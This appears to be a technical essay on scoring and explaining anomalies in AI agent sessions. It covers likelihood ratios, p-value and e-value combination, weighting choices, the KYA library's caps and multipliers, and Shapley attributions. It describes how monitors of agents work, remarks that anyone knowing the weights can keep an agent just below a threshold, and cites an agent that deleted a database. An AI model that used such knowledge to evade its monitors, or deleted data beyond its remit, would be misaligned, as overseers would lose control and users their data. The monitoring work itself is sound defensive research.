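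Turing's team counted in decibans, which are tenths of a base-10 log unit. Good considered one deciban to be about the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive, which suggests that a breakdown for reviewers needs only one decimal place. (The second decimal below is there so that readers can check the sums.)

A weight of evidence always compares two hypotheses. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) counts this in its favour because it holds that good explanations are contrastive. A reviewer should keep in mind which two hypotheses are being compared. Five refusals may be strong evidence for an attack over ordinary work. But if badly written instructions cause refusals as often as attacks do, the same five refusals are no evidence for an attack over bad instructions.

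### One session, line by line

Suppose a session of an office agent has the five signals below. The percentages are invented.

| Signal | In bad sessions | In ordinary sessions | Likelihood ratio | Weight of evidence | Rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-seen external recipient | 40% | 2% | 20 | +1.30 | 1.70 |
| Recent sensitive read | 50% | 10% | 5 | +0.70 | 1.00 |
| Tool calls above the 99th percentile | 10% | 1% | 10 | +1.00 | 2.00 |
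| Three or more refusals | 20% | 5% | 4 | +0.60 | 1.30 |
| Action matches the task | 30% | 90% | 1/3 | −0.48 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 1,333 | +3.12 | 6.05 |

If 1 in 10,000 sessions is bad, the initial log-odds are −4.00. Adding 3.12 gives −0.88, which means odds of about 0.13, or a 12% chance that the session is bad. This probability depends heavily on the base rate. At 1 in 1,000, the same breakdown would give 57%, and at 1 in 100,000, just over 1%.

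The line for the matching action affects the result more than its size suggests. If the action had not matched the task, the ratio would have been 70% to 10%, the line would have been +0.85 instead of −0.48, and the chance would have been 74%.

An absent signal is evidence too. If the email had gone to a known recipient, the ratio would have been 60% to 98%, or −0.21 on the log scale. A score that adds points for signals that are present but subtracts none for absent ones will overstate the odds.

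The last column shows why a signal's rarity can overstate the evidence that a session is bad. The number of tool calls has the highest rarity score, 2, but its weight of evidence is only 1, below that of the new recipient, because only 1 in 10 bad sessions has so many calls. Most sessions with a very high number of calls are probably long jobs. A signal's weight of evidence is its rarity among ordinary sessions minus its rarity among bad ones, so scoring by rarity alone assumes that every signal appears in every bad session. Rarity scores also can't lower a session's total, so the matching action adds 0.05 even though it is reassuring.

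Good also points out that the likelihood ratio is always smaller than 1 divided by the tail probability. In an example with a die that may be loaded, a result with a tail probability of about 1 in 1,670 has a likelihood ratio of only about 100.

The drawback of the likelihood ratio is that it requires knowing how bad sessions behave. Ordinary sessions are plentiful, so the 2% for new recipients is easy to estimate. But if the 40% came from 4 out of 10 known bad sessions, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, which would put the contribution between 0.8 and 1.6. An operator with no record of bad sessions would have to use staged attacks or expert judgement, and real attackers may behave differently. This is probably why HBOS, LODA and ECOD, which need no labelled cases, are still attractive even though they measure only rarity.

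Even correct ratios can mislead in a single case. *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence* (Good, 2003) describes Turing's result that, when totals follow a bell curve, their standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of their average. If a set of signals yields 10 decibans on average in favour of the truth, the total will still favour the wrong conclusion in about one case in seven.

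### Counting the same evidence twice

The 12% estimate is right only if the signals are independent, both among bad sessions and among ordinary ones. New recipients and sensitive reads are unlikely to be. Suppose they occur together in 30% of bad sessions and 1% of ordinary ones, rather than the 20% and 0.2% expected under independence. Their joint likelihood ratio is then 30, instead of the 100 we got by multiplying 20 by 5. The total falls from 3.12 to 2.60, and the chance that the session is bad falls from 12% to about 4%.

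Dependence of this kind is hard to avoid, because "bad" covers several kinds of session. Suppose half of the bad sessions are data thefts, of which 80% have a new recipient and 75% have a sensitive read. In the other half, none have a new recipient and 25% have a sensitive read. Even if the two signals are independent within each half, they are dependent across all bad sessions, of which 40% have a new recipient, 50% have a sensitive read, and 30% have both, as in the example. Good notes that independence usually requires both hypotheses to be simple, and "this session is bad in some way" is not a simple hypothesis.

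The error grows with the number of overlapping signals. If one email to a stranger sets off four signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, a naive sum multiplies the odds by 10,000. That single email would move a session from a base rate of 1 in 10,000 to an even chance.

There is an exact rule for dependent evidence, which *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) extends to any number of signals:

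W(A and B) = W(A) + W(B given A)

The second term compares how often B appears in bad and ordinary sessions that already have A. A signal that only repeats another adds zero, as Good points out. In the example, the new recipient contributes 1.30, and the sensitive read then adds only 0.18, because it appears in 75% of the bad sessions with a new recipient and 50% of the ordinary ones. If the sensitive read comes first, it contributes 0.70 and the new recipient adds 0.78. Both orders total 1.48, but a reviewer who saw only the first breakdown would think the sensitive read hardly mattered.

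Operators can test for overlap without knowing its source. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) describes a property that a true weight of evidence must have. For example, a score of 3 should occur 1,000 times as often among bad cases as among ordinary ones. If it occurs only 300 times as often, either the score includes some evidence twice or the percentages behind it are wrong. The test requires many bad sessions, and few operators of agents are likely to have enough.

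### Correcting for overlap

The most direct remedy is to merge related signals into one line. The breakdown would then show "new recipient and sensitive read: +1.48" instead of two lines that add up to 2.00, which also avoids the arbitrary split. The line needs a likelihood ratio for every combination:

| Recipient and read | In bad sessions | In ordinary sessions | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
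| New recipient, sensitive read | 30% | 1% | +1.48 |
| New recipient only | 10% | 1% | +1.00 |
| Sensitive read only | 20% | 9% | +0.35 |
| Neither | 40% | 89% | −0.35 |

Two signals have four possible combinations, but five have 32, and most of those would contain no bad sessions. Grouping is therefore practical for pairs and perhaps triples. For larger groups, an operator could count only the strongest signal present, which discards some evidence but avoids double counting.

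Operators who score by rarity have other options, based on p-values. A p-value is the probability that an ordinary session would look at least as unusual as this one, so the tail probabilities above are p-values. Multiplying several of them doesn't give another p-value, even if they are independent, because a session has many ways to reach a low product. Fisher's method, from 1932, corrects for this. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, give the rule. If K p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, then

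−2 ln(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K)

follows a chi-squared distribution, a standard curve, with 2K degrees of freedom. Take four continuous signals with p-values of 0.02, 0.10, 0.01 and 0.05. Their product is one in a million, but Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of about 1 in 1,800. At 10,000 ordinary sessions a day, that is the difference between a false alert every few months and five or six a day. The breakdown stays the same, since each signal still contributes its own logarithm. Only the interpretation of the total changes.

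Fisher's method assumes that the signals are independent, and in 1975 Morton Brown published a correction for correlated signals. For K signals, correlation leaves the average of Fisher's sum at M = 2K but changes its variance V, so Brown divides the sum by V/2M and uses 2M²/V degrees of freedom. If the logarithms of two of the four p-values have a correlation of 0.5, the combined p-value rises from 1 in 1,800 to roughly 1 in 600. The operator can estimate the correlations from ordinary sessions, without examples of bad ones. But the correction is approximate, and the correlations may well be stronger in extreme sessions than in the ordinary ones used to estimate them.

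Conformal p-values avoid modelling the overlap altogether. The operator sets aside n ordinary sessions, computes the total score S of each, and ranks the new session among them:

p = (1 + number of set-aside sessions scoring at least S) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 9,999 set-aside sessions score 3.12 or more, the p-value is 5 in 10,000. An ordinary session has at most a 5 in 10,000 chance of a p-value that low, however strongly the signals overlap, because the set-aside sessions contain the same overlap. This guarantee holds only if new ordinary sessions resemble the set-aside ones, so an update to the agent could break it. With n set-aside sessions, the p-value can't go below 1/(n + 1), so a very strict threshold requires a very large number of them. The method corrects only the total, so separate lines in the breakdown may still show the same event twice, which is a good reason to combine the method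 with grouping.

### Averaging e-values

The guarantee from e-values holds however the signals are related. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average over ordinary sessions is at most 1, so an ordinary session has at most a 1 in c chance of an e-value of c or more. Likelihood ratios are e-values. For example, the new-recipient signal is present in 2% of ordinary sessions, with a ratio of 20, and absent in the other 98%, with a ratio of 0.61, so the average is 0.40 + 0.60 = 1.

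Vovk and Wang show that the average of several e-values is also an e-value, even if they depend on each other. A weighted average is too, if the operator fixes the weights in advance and they add up to 1. The product is an e-value if the e-values are independent, or if each one is valid given those before it.

An average is also easy to break down by signal. With equal weights, the five signals in the worked session contribute 4.00, 1.00, 2.00, 0.80 and 0.07, which add up to 7.87. But keeping the guarantee means accepting a much lower score. The average supports only the claim that at most 1 in 7.87 ordinary sessions would score this high, whereas the product of the same five ratios is 1,333. If the operator wanted at most 1 false alarm in 1,000 ordinary sessions and set the threshold at 1,000, the average could never reach it, because it would be only 9.2 even with every signal at its most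 suspicious.

A compromise is to average the ratios within a group of related signals and multiply across groups. The ratios for the new recipient and the sensitive read average 12.5, and multiplying by the other three ratios gives 167. The correct joint ratio would give 400, but to calculate it the operator would need to know how often the two signals occur together. The compromise avoids this, though it still requires the groups to be independent of one another.

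For agents, multiplying scores over time may be more useful. Suppose a detector scores each turn by how many times more likely it would be in a bad session than in an ordinary one, given everything earlier in the session. The running product is then a valid e-value even though the turns depend on each other. Ville's inequality extends the bound on false alarms to the highest value the product ever reaches, so the detector can check after every turn without exceeding that bound. But estimating how likely each turn is, given the whole session so far, takes a much richer model than a table of percentages.

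Operators who have no examples of bad sessions can convert p-values into e-values. One formula from Vovk and Wang is e = κp^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5. The most any conversion could give for that p-value is 1/p, or 100, and no single conversion reaches 1/p for every p-value.

Vovk and Wang also quote a rule of thumb from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which treats an e-value above 100 as decisive evidence. That label doesn't suit alerts, because the rule leaves out the base rate of bad sessions. The worked session has a product of 1,333 but only a 12% chance of being bad, even if all its signals are independent. The bound on false alarms also depends on an accurate baseline. If new recipients really appear in 4% of ordinary sessions rather than 2%, that signal's e-value averages 1.39, and its bound rises from 1 in c to 1.39 in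 c.

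## Who sets the weights, and what do caps and multipliers do to the breakdown?

The weights in an anomaly score can come from people, data, or both. An operator with hundreds of confirmed incidents can fit weights to them, but most operators of AI agents probably have only a few. They have to choose weights with little evidence, and their choice affects every breakdown that reviewers read. Many designers also add caps, which limit how much one part can contribute to the score, and multipliers, which raise the whole score when certain conditions occur together. Both can make a breakdown misleading even if the weights are good.

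### Expert judgement and equal weights

Experts can set weights without any incident data. A security team can decide in an afternoon that an attempt to read another customer's data counts five times as much as a refused tool call. But nothing in this process reveals a mistake, and with few incidents it may take years for one to show. KYA ("Know Your Agents"), an open-source library that scores AI agents, uses weights set by hand. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026), a preprint by the library's developer, derives them from governance documents, the developer's own attack tests and expert judgement, and acknowledges that they are not calibrated against real incidents.

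A simpler option is to give every signal the same weight. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes calls a linear model "proper" if its weights are chosen to predict the outcome best, as in regression, and "improper" if they come from a cruder method. Dawes presents evidence that even improper models predict better than clinical intuition, and describes equal weights as "quite robust".

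*The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) retells one of Dawes's examples, a formula with no fitted weights that predicts whether a couple is happy from how often they have sex minus how often they argue. In one dataset, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of the 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued.

Equal weights do well with small samples because fitted weights partly reflect which cases happened to be in the sample. In a passage Cook quotes on his blog, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman writes that an equal-weight formula is likely to predict new cases as accurately as a regression fitted to the original sample, and that later research often found equal weights better.

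A score with equal weights may be nearly as good as one with ideal weights. If two signals are independent and on the same scale, and their ideal weights are 2 and 1, the equally weighted score has a correlation of 0.95 with the ideal score. An operator could easily do worse by estimating the weights from a dozen incidents. But if the ideal weights are 10 and 1, the correlation drops to 0.77. Such unequal ideal weights may be common with agents, since one attempt to read another customer's data is probably much stronger evidence of a problem than an unusually long session.

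Dawes's evidence also comes from predicting outcomes such as students' grades, not rare attacks. Even with equal weights, experts still have to choose the signals and decide whether high or low values of each are worrying. Equal weights also count a useless signal as much as a useful one, and count the same event several times when signals overlap.

### Fitting weights to confirmed incidents

Logistic regression is the standard way to fit an additive score to labelled cases. It models the log-odds that a session is bad:

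ln [p / (1 − p)] = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

where p is the probability that the session is bad. The software chooses b and the weights that make the observed labels most probable. Because it fits all the weights together, signals that overlap share the credit instead of each claiming all of it.

The method needs examples of both bad and ordinary sessions, but they don't have to be in their natural proportions. An operator can train on every bad session and a random sample of ordinary ones because, if the model is right, this changes only b. An operator who trains on equal numbers of each and then monitors a system where 1 session in 10,000 is bad has to lower b by about 9.2, the natural logarithm of 9,999. Without this correction, the ranking of sessions stays the same but the probabilities are far too high.

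Weights fitted to only a few incidents are unreliable. Suppose an operator has six confirmed incidents, and all six involved a first-seen email recipient. No session without a new recipient was bad, so the best-fitting weight for that signal is infinite. The usual remedy is a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. The operator can also pull them towards the experts' weights, so that the scores rely mostly on expert judgement at first and more on the data as incidents accumulate.

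Even with plenty of labels, fitted weights are easy to misread. Walusimbi and Ssentongo (2026), in *An AI Security Agent for University ACMIS*, fitted a score for monitoring the human users of a university's records system, not AI agents. They had 12,310 attack sessions, all simulated. Their score is a weighted average of three detectors, whose fitted weights are

- 0.606 for unusual sequences of actions
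- 0.053 for high counts, such as repeated failed logins
- 0.341 for unusual links between accounts, devices and other parts of the system.

Walusimbi and Ssentongo explain that the count detector has a low weight because the sequence detector already covers most of what the count detector would add. In a breakdown of a password-guessing attack, the count could contribute at most 0.053 to a score from 0 to 1, even though a hundred failed logins might be the clearest evidence in the log. The breakdown alone doesn't show whether a signal has a low fitted weight because it is redundant or because it is uninformative.

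The weights also determine which detectors can raise an alert alone. The link detector can't raise the score above 0.341 by itself. The system only logs when the score is below 0.35, so another detector would have to contribute at least slightly before the system did more.

### Small whole numbers

Some designers restrict the weights to small whole numbers so that people can add up the score themselves. *Interactivity and Transparency in Medical Risk Assessment with Supersparse Linear Integer Models* (2019) defines risk scores as simple models that people use by adding and subtracting a few numbers. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) says these scores are common in medicine, criminal justice and credit scoring.

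One way to produce whole-number weights is to fit a logistic regression and round its weights. For example, weights of 1.4, 0.6 and 0.4 become 1, 1 and 0, so the second signal counts as much as the first and the third no longer counts at all. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* warns that rounding and scaling can damage a score's calibration (the match between predicted and actual risk) in ways that are hard to repair. Its method, RiskSLIM, instead searches among whole-number weights for those that minimise the same error measure as logistic regression, while using few signals.

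RiskSLIM's predecessor, SLIM, shows how rare incidents can defeat such a search. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) gives a simplified version of what SLIM minimises, which is, apart from a further penalty on large weights,

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of signals used

where λ sets the price of adding a signal. If 10 of 10,000 sessions are bad, a scorecard that never raises an alert misclassifies only 0.1% of them. With λ at 0.001, even a signal that identified all ten bad sessions perfectly would not improve the total. The operator would have to make a missed incident cost more than a false alert.

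RiskSLIM's error measure is finer-grained because it uses predicted probabilities instead of counting mistakes. But with only ten incidents, many scorecards would probably fit about equally well. Each would give reviewers a different breakdown of the same session, and there would be no basis in the data for choosing among them.

### Learning from analysts' verdicts

An operator who starts with expert or equal weights can adjust them as analysts close alerts. Das and colleagues (2016) update the weights of an additive detector after each analyst verdict. A simple update rule lowers the weights of signals that contributed to a false alert and raises the weights of signals that contributed to a true one.

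For example, suppose a session has a value of 4 for tool calls and 1 for refusals. Both signals have a weight of 1, so the session scores 5. An analyst finds that the session was only a long job. If the rule subtracts a tenth of each signal's value from its weight, the weights become 0.6 and 0.9, and the same session would now score 3.3. Similar long jobs then rank lower in the queue, so analysts spend less time on them.

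This method needs a steady supply of analysts' verdicts but no archive of past incidents. But when incidents are rare, most verdicts are "harmless", so most updates lower weights. A signal that appears in many false alerts and a few real attacks could lose much of its weight before analysts have confirmed enough attacks to raise it again. Analysts also judge only sessions that scored high enough to reach them, so the system learns nothing from an attack that scored low. Reviewing a few randomly chosen low-scoring sessions would help a little, but at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, nearly all of them would be harmless.

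KYA handles feedback more cautiously. After staff resolve a critical incident, it proposes higher weights for the factors that were present, but these take effect only if a person approves them. Quadri argues that automatic changes would let a single false positive silently weaken the system. Customers can set weights above the defaults but not below them, although the platform's administrators can change the defaults.

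These safeguards make it harder for an attacker or a careless employee to switch off a warning, but they also stop customers from correcting a default that is too high. KYA may also propose a higher weight for write access after an incident caused by an agent that could write to a database, even if harmless agents have write access just as often. To judge that proposal, an approver would need the factor's likelihood ratio, which is hard to estimate from a handful of incidents.

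### Scoring code written by a language model

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as Detector*, had a language model write the scoring program. They gave it a summary of normal records, including the average and range of each numerical feature, the frequency of each category, estimated dependencies between features, and up to 100 typical records. The model then wrote Python code that scores new records on three terms:

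S = S_outlier + S_causal + S_density

The outlier term measures how far individual features are from their normal values. The causal term rises when a feature is abnormal but the features it usually depends on are normal. The density term measures how unusual the whole combination of numerical values is. Each term has a fixed maximum, so none can dominate and the total stays between 0 and 100.

Unlike a language model judge, the program uses arithmetic that an operator can read, and it always gives the same record the same score. The three terms break down the score, but a reviewer would also want to see which features raised each term.

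The method doesn't need labelled incidents, but without them nobody can tell whether the program works. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on general tables of data, not agent logs. Across 12 tables with both numbers and categories, its average AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.70 for the best of 15 other detectors. Results varied widely between tables, with an AUC of 0.97 on smart-meter data, 0.71 on online shopping fraud, and 0.52, barely better than guessing, on simulated security logs. None of the other detectors scored above 0.53 on those logs, so the logs may contain little to find. An operator without labelled incidents would not know which of these results to expect from their own program.

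The average AUC also varied modestly with the language model, from 0.71 with DeepSeek V3.2 to 0.72 with GPT-5.2 and 0.74 with Gemini 3.0. Models with similar averages can still produce different formulas, so two operators with the same records might show their reviewers different breakdowns. An operator who uses this method should generate the code once, have someone review it, and keep that version.

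### How KYA builds a score

Once someone has chosen the weights, KYA computes a static score from 0 to 100 based on the agent's configuration, and a runtime score from 0 to 50 based on violations over a set period, by default the last 24 hours. Operators see the sum, capped at 100. Strictly speaking, these scores measure risk rather than anomaly, because neither compares the agent with a baseline. But the design choices are the same as in an additive anomaly score.

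The static score has 21 factors. These are some of the most important:

| Factor | Points | If several apply | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 5 | | |
| Tools that can change data | 4 each | Sum | None |
| Tools that only administrators may use | 8 each | Sum | None |
| Human oversight | From 0 (human in the loop) to 30 (none) | | |
| Sensitivity of the data | 15 for personal data, 30 for health data, 60 for top secret | Maximum | 60 |
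| Technical powers | 10 for sending data out, 20 for running code, 25 for shell access | Sum | 60 |
| Where the agent runs | 0 in development, 15 in production, 25 in a classified enclave | Maximum | 25 |

Anyone can look up these numbers and dispute them, which is an advantage over an opaque detector. But people who know the weights can also game them by adjusting an agent's configuration or behaviour to stay just below a threshold.

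### Maximum or sum

KYA takes the maximum for data sensitivity and the sum for technical powers. Quadri reasons that an agent with access to health data is already high-stakes, so access to less sensitive data as well should not add points. But an agent that can both run code and use a shell (a command line that controls the computer) is more dangerous than one that can do only one of these.

The first argument is more convincing than the second. Shell access normally lets an agent run code anyway, so adding 25 and 20 seems to count much of the same power twice.

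The choice also changes how a reviewer should read each line. Suppose an agent handles secret data, worth 55 points, and data under US arms-export rules, worth 50. The breakdown shows 55 points for secret data. If the operator removes the agent's access to the secret data, the score falls by only 5, because the export data then sets the maximum. A clearer display would include the second-highest value, such as "secret data +55 (export-controlled data, 50, not added)".

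A capped sum can cause the same surprise. KYA gives 25 points for shell access, 20 for running code and 30 for running containers (isolated software packages). These add up to 75, which KYA caps at 60. Removing the 20 points for running code leaves 55, so the score again falls by only 5.

### Do two kinds of violation outrank ten of one kind?

The runtime score draws on six kinds of violation: refused tool calls, attempts to use tools outside the agent's approved list, actions that a policy check blocked, attempts to reach another customer's data, data leaks, and policy violations such as successful prompt injections. The formula is

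runtime score = min(50, Σ w × log₂(1 + c))

where c is the number of violations of one kind and w is that kind's weight. The logarithm makes each repeat count less than the one before. The first violation adds w, the second adds 0.58w, and the tenth adds only 0.14w. This prevents a very active agent from reaching the maximum just by repeating the same mistake.

With equal weights, the formula scores ten out-of-scope tool calls higher than one out-of-scope call plus one leak of personal data. Quadri claims the opposite, saying that the formula rewards breadth over depth. But the ten calls score w × log₂(11) = 3.46w, while the two different violations score w + w = 2w. It would take one violation each of four different kinds, or 4w, to outrank the ten calls.

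The claim holds only if a leak weighs more than 2.46 times as much as an out-of-scope call. That may well be true in KYA. A separate trust score in the same library deducts 3 points for an out-of-scope call and 10 for a leak. With those numbers as weights, the pair scores 13 and the ten calls score 10.4. But if the second violation were a refused tool call, for which the trust score deducts 2, the pair would score only 5. In Quadri's example, then, the pair scores higher mainly because a leak has a high weight.

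For the same total number of violations, the formula gives a higher score to different kinds than to repeats of one kind. With equal weights, three different violations score 3w and three of the same kind score 2w. This can inflate the score when one event counts as several kinds. In one of Quadri's scenarios, an agent tries to export loan applicants' data with a tool it isn't allowed to use. The attempt produces a refused call, a policy violation and an out-of-scope call, so with equal weights it scores 3w, as much as seven separate out-of-scope calls that each triggered only that signal.

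The score is still additive with the logarithm, because each contribution depends on only one signal. But the breakdown should show the count next to the contribution. Otherwise a reviewer who sees a contribution double might assume that the violations doubled too, when they may have risen from 3 to 15.

### What multipliers add

KYA adds up the static factors, then multiplies the total if certain conditions occur together. It names ten such combinations and gives each a multiplier of at least 1. For instance, an agent that runs code and accepts user input gets 1.5, because an attacker could use the input to make it run harmful code. The product of the multipliers can't exceed 2, and the final score can't exceed 100.

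The named combinations are useful in a breakdown because they show the reviewer why the score rose. But the number of points a multiplier adds depends on every other factor in the score. Multiplying by 1.5 adds 20 points to an agent with 40 and 30 points to an agent with 60, even if the second agent's extra 20 points have nothing to do with running code. A separate line for the pair of signals would add the same number of points to every agent that shows both.

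Quadri tested the effect of multipliers by scoring six invented agents with and without them. KYA sorts scores into four bands: low (0–29), medium (30–59), high (60–84) and critical (85–100).

| Invented agent | Sum of factors | Multiplier | Final score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, can write, in production | 86 | 1.30 | 100 | Critical, unchanged |
| Runs code, accepts user input | 63 | 1.50 | 94 | High to critical |
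| Self-hosted model with personal data | 64 | 1.20 | 77 | High, unchanged |
| Delegates to an untrusted chain of agents | 57 | 1.20 | 68 | Medium to high |
| Modelled on an agent that deleted a database | 100 | 1.95 | 100 | Critical, unchanged |
| Harmless, read-only | 34 | 1.00 | 34 | Medium, unchanged |

Two of the six agents moved to a higher band. Quadri concludes that multipliers matter most for agents of moderate risk, which is plausible because the riskiest agents are already in the top band. But the test doesn't show that the two agents belong in the higher band, because the developer ran it on agents they had invented and had no outcomes to compare with the scores. The agent that delegates to an untrusted chain needed only three more points to move up, so adding a line worth three points to the breakdown would have had the same effect.

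Quadri also checks the score against a real case, an agent on the coding platform Replit that deleted a database in July 2025. A reconstruction of that agent from public accounts scores 91, which is critical. Quadri acknowledges that a score computed after the fact doesn't show that KYA would have detected the problem in advance. In another test in the preprint, KYA blocks or flags 89% of 1,200 attack prompts, but that measures whether it detects violations, not whether the weights combine them well.

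### When a cap breaks the sum

Caps can prevent a trivial signal from dominating a score. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a risk score for agents at financial institutions:

R = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × T

Impact runs from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. T is a weighted count of the agent's tools, capped at 20. One of the 17 simulated agents only searches documents but has 60 read-only tools, each worth half a point. The cap lowers its T from 30 to 20, so the tools contribute 8 points and the agent scores 9.2, below the middle risk tier, which begins at 15.2.

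Narayanan and Nagaraj say that tool breadth alone can therefore never lift an agent's tier, which is true if the agent has little else in its score. But an agent with an impact of 5 and an autonomy of 4 already scores 12, so the same 60 tools would bring it to 20 and into the middle tier. The cap also hides differences between toolsets, since four tools that can make irreversible transfers, at 5 points each, reach the same T of 20 as the 60 read-only ones.

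A cap on a single signal leaves the score additive, as long as the breakdown shows the contribution after the cap. A cap on the total doesn't. The first agent in Quadri's test has 86 points from its factors and a multiplier of 1.3, which gives 111.8, but KYA displays 100. A breakdown that lists only the factors adds up to 86, and one that includes the multiplier adds up to 111.8. The display can fix this by giving the multiplier and the cap their own lines:

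| Part of the score | Points |
|---|---|
| All factors, each on its own line | 86.0 |
| Autonomous agent with write access in production (× 1.3) | +25.8 |
| Cap at 100 | −11.8 |
| Displayed score | 100.0 |

Showing the multiplier on a separate line keeps each factor at its published value, so a reviewer can check it against the table. Multiplying each factor by 1.3 would also give the right total before the cap, but a tool worth 8 points in the table would then appear as 10.4.

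If two multipliers apply, it is best to show their combined effect on one line, because the points each one adds depend on the order in which they are applied. For example, with a total of 100 and multipliers of 1.5 and 1.3, applying the 1.5 first adds 50 points, and the 1.3 then adds 45. In the reverse order, the 1.3 adds 30 and the 1.5 adds 65. The combined line shows +95 in both cases.

The line for the cap also lets the reviewer see that changes to an agent may not alter its displayed score. If the operator removed an 8-point administrator tool from the first agent, the factors would fall to 78 and the uncapped score to 101.4, so the display would still read 100. The operator might conclude that the tool didn't matter. The cap also gives this agent the same score as the one modelled on the database deletion, which would score at least 195 uncapped. An operator who wants to rank agents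 or track improvements should keep the uncapped score and use the capped one only for display.

Designers should also test that a breakdown's lines produce its score, because even published examples may not. Quadri gives two breakdowns of the same invented loan-review agent, both for a score of 77. The agent has no human oversight in the first, which adds 30 points, and a hybrid arrangement in the second, which adds 10. Both breakdowns include a multiplier of 1.25, so the points should total about 62 before it is applied. The first breakdown's points total 68 even without the starting value of 5, while the second's total 59 with it. The second lists only the main contributions, so small factors could explain its gap, but the first would need negative factors that it doesn't mention.

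## Can an opaque detector's score be broken down afterwards, and is the breakdown right?

A reviewer can check an additive score by adding up the contributions from each signal. Many detectors, such as the set of decision trees that Yu and colleagues tested on agent sessions, don't compute their scores as a sum over signals, so an operator can break down those scores only with post-hoc attribution, which estimates each signal's contribution after the detector has produced the score.

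Software can almost always break down an opaque detector's score afterwards, but it is harder to tell whether the breakdown is right, partly because "right" can mean two things. A breakdown is faithful if it reflects how the detector arrived at the score, and accurate if it points to what was wrong with the session. A faithful breakdown of a bad detector's score will often be inaccurate. A breakdown can also be accurate but unfaithful, if it points to the real fault when the detector raised the alert for some other reason.

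### Shapley values

Suppose a detector gives a session a score of 60 because of two signals, refused tool calls and a new email recipient. With neither signal the score would be 0, with only the refused calls it would be 10, and with only the new recipient it would be 20. Together the signals add 30 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and there is no obvious way to divide those 30 points between them.

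The Shapley value, the rule behind SHAP, originally divided a team's winnings among the players of a game. It adds the signals one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds:

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 10 | 50 |
| B first, then A | 40 | 20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 25 | 35 |

For n signals, the contribution of signal i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

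where the sum runs over every set S of signals that leaves out i, |S| is the number of signals in the set, and v(S) is the score when only the signals in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the signals in S come before i.

*On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values* (Takeishi and Kawahara, 2020) lists the properties that make the Shapley rule popular. The contributions add up to the total, signals that contribute equally get equal amounts, and a signal that never changes the score gets zero. But splitting a joint effect equally is still a convention. If two signals add 10 and 20 points separately and an extra 30 when they occur together, the Shapley breakdown shows 25 and 35, which hides the effect of the combination. An additive score with a term for the pair would show 10, 20 and 30 on separate lines, so the reviewer could see that the combination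 mattered.

The number of sets doubles with each added signal, so software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample. The 42 signals in Yu and colleagues' detector form about 4.4 trillion sets. Takeishi and Kawahara's sample size for 42 signals would be 2,132 sets. But for detectors made of decision trees, an algorithm called TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values quickly.

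### When is a signal absent?

A detector needs a number for every signal, so a signal can't simply be left out. To calculate the score "without" the refused calls, the software has to put some other number in their place, and the choice of replacement affects every signal's contribution.

A common choice for replacing a suspicious value is the average. Suppose half of an agent's jobs are small (10 records in 1 minute) and half are large (500 records in 40 minutes). The average is 255 records in about 20 minutes, which matches none of the agent's jobs. Replacing one suspicious value with the average may therefore make a job even stranger, and its score could rise.

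The software could instead average the score over sessions that share the values it keeps. But if a kept value is abnormal, there may be no such sessions. This approach can also attribute part of the score to a signal the detector doesn't use, because that signal usually rises and falls with one it does use.

Takeishi and Kawahara propose a definition made for anomaly scores:

v(S) = the lowest score of any case near x that keeps the observed values of the signals in S

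where x is the flagged case. Suppose the agent reads 500 records in 1 minute. If the software keeps the 500 records, it can change the duration to 40 minutes and the score drops to almost nothing. If it keeps the 1 minute, it can change the records to 10, with the same result. Only the two values together produce a high score, so each gets half of it. That seems right, since neither value is unusual alone.

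Someone still has to decide what counts as "near". The method adds a penalty for moving far from the observed values, and in the paper's tests the results changed little over a hundredfold range of penalties. As a shortcut, it runs the search only with no signal fixed or with one fixed, then averages those results to estimate the results for larger sets of fixed signals. The search needs the slope of the score, so it doesn't work with most detectors made of decision trees.

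### Planting a fault and looking for it

To test accuracy, Takeishi and Kawahara took normal cases from six public datasets, mostly medical, and altered one randomly chosen feature in each, usually shifting it by one to two standard deviations. They used four detectors to check how highly seven explanation methods ranked the altered feature. Their measure, the mean reciprocal rank, is the average of 1 divided by the rank, so a method scores 1 if it always ranks the altered feature first and 0.5 if always second.

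These are the results for four of the methods with one of the detectors, a Gaussian mixture, which models normal data as a blend of bell curves:

| Dataset (number of features) | Each feature scored alone | Integrated gradients | SHAP with fixed references | Takeishi and Kawahara's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid (6) | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Breast cancer (9) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
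| Network connections (10) | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Lymph scans (59) | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Musk molecules (166) | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Heart rhythm (274) | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.58 |

The new definition of absence helps on most of these datasets, but not on the network data, which is the closest to security work. The ranking of methods also changes with the detector. On the musk data, scoring each feature alone gets 0.06 with the Gaussian mixture and 0.98 with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild normal cases. Among the four methods based on Shapley values or close relatives, Takeishi and Kawahara's was best or tied for best in 15 of the 24 combinations of dataset and detector. They suggest using several methods together.

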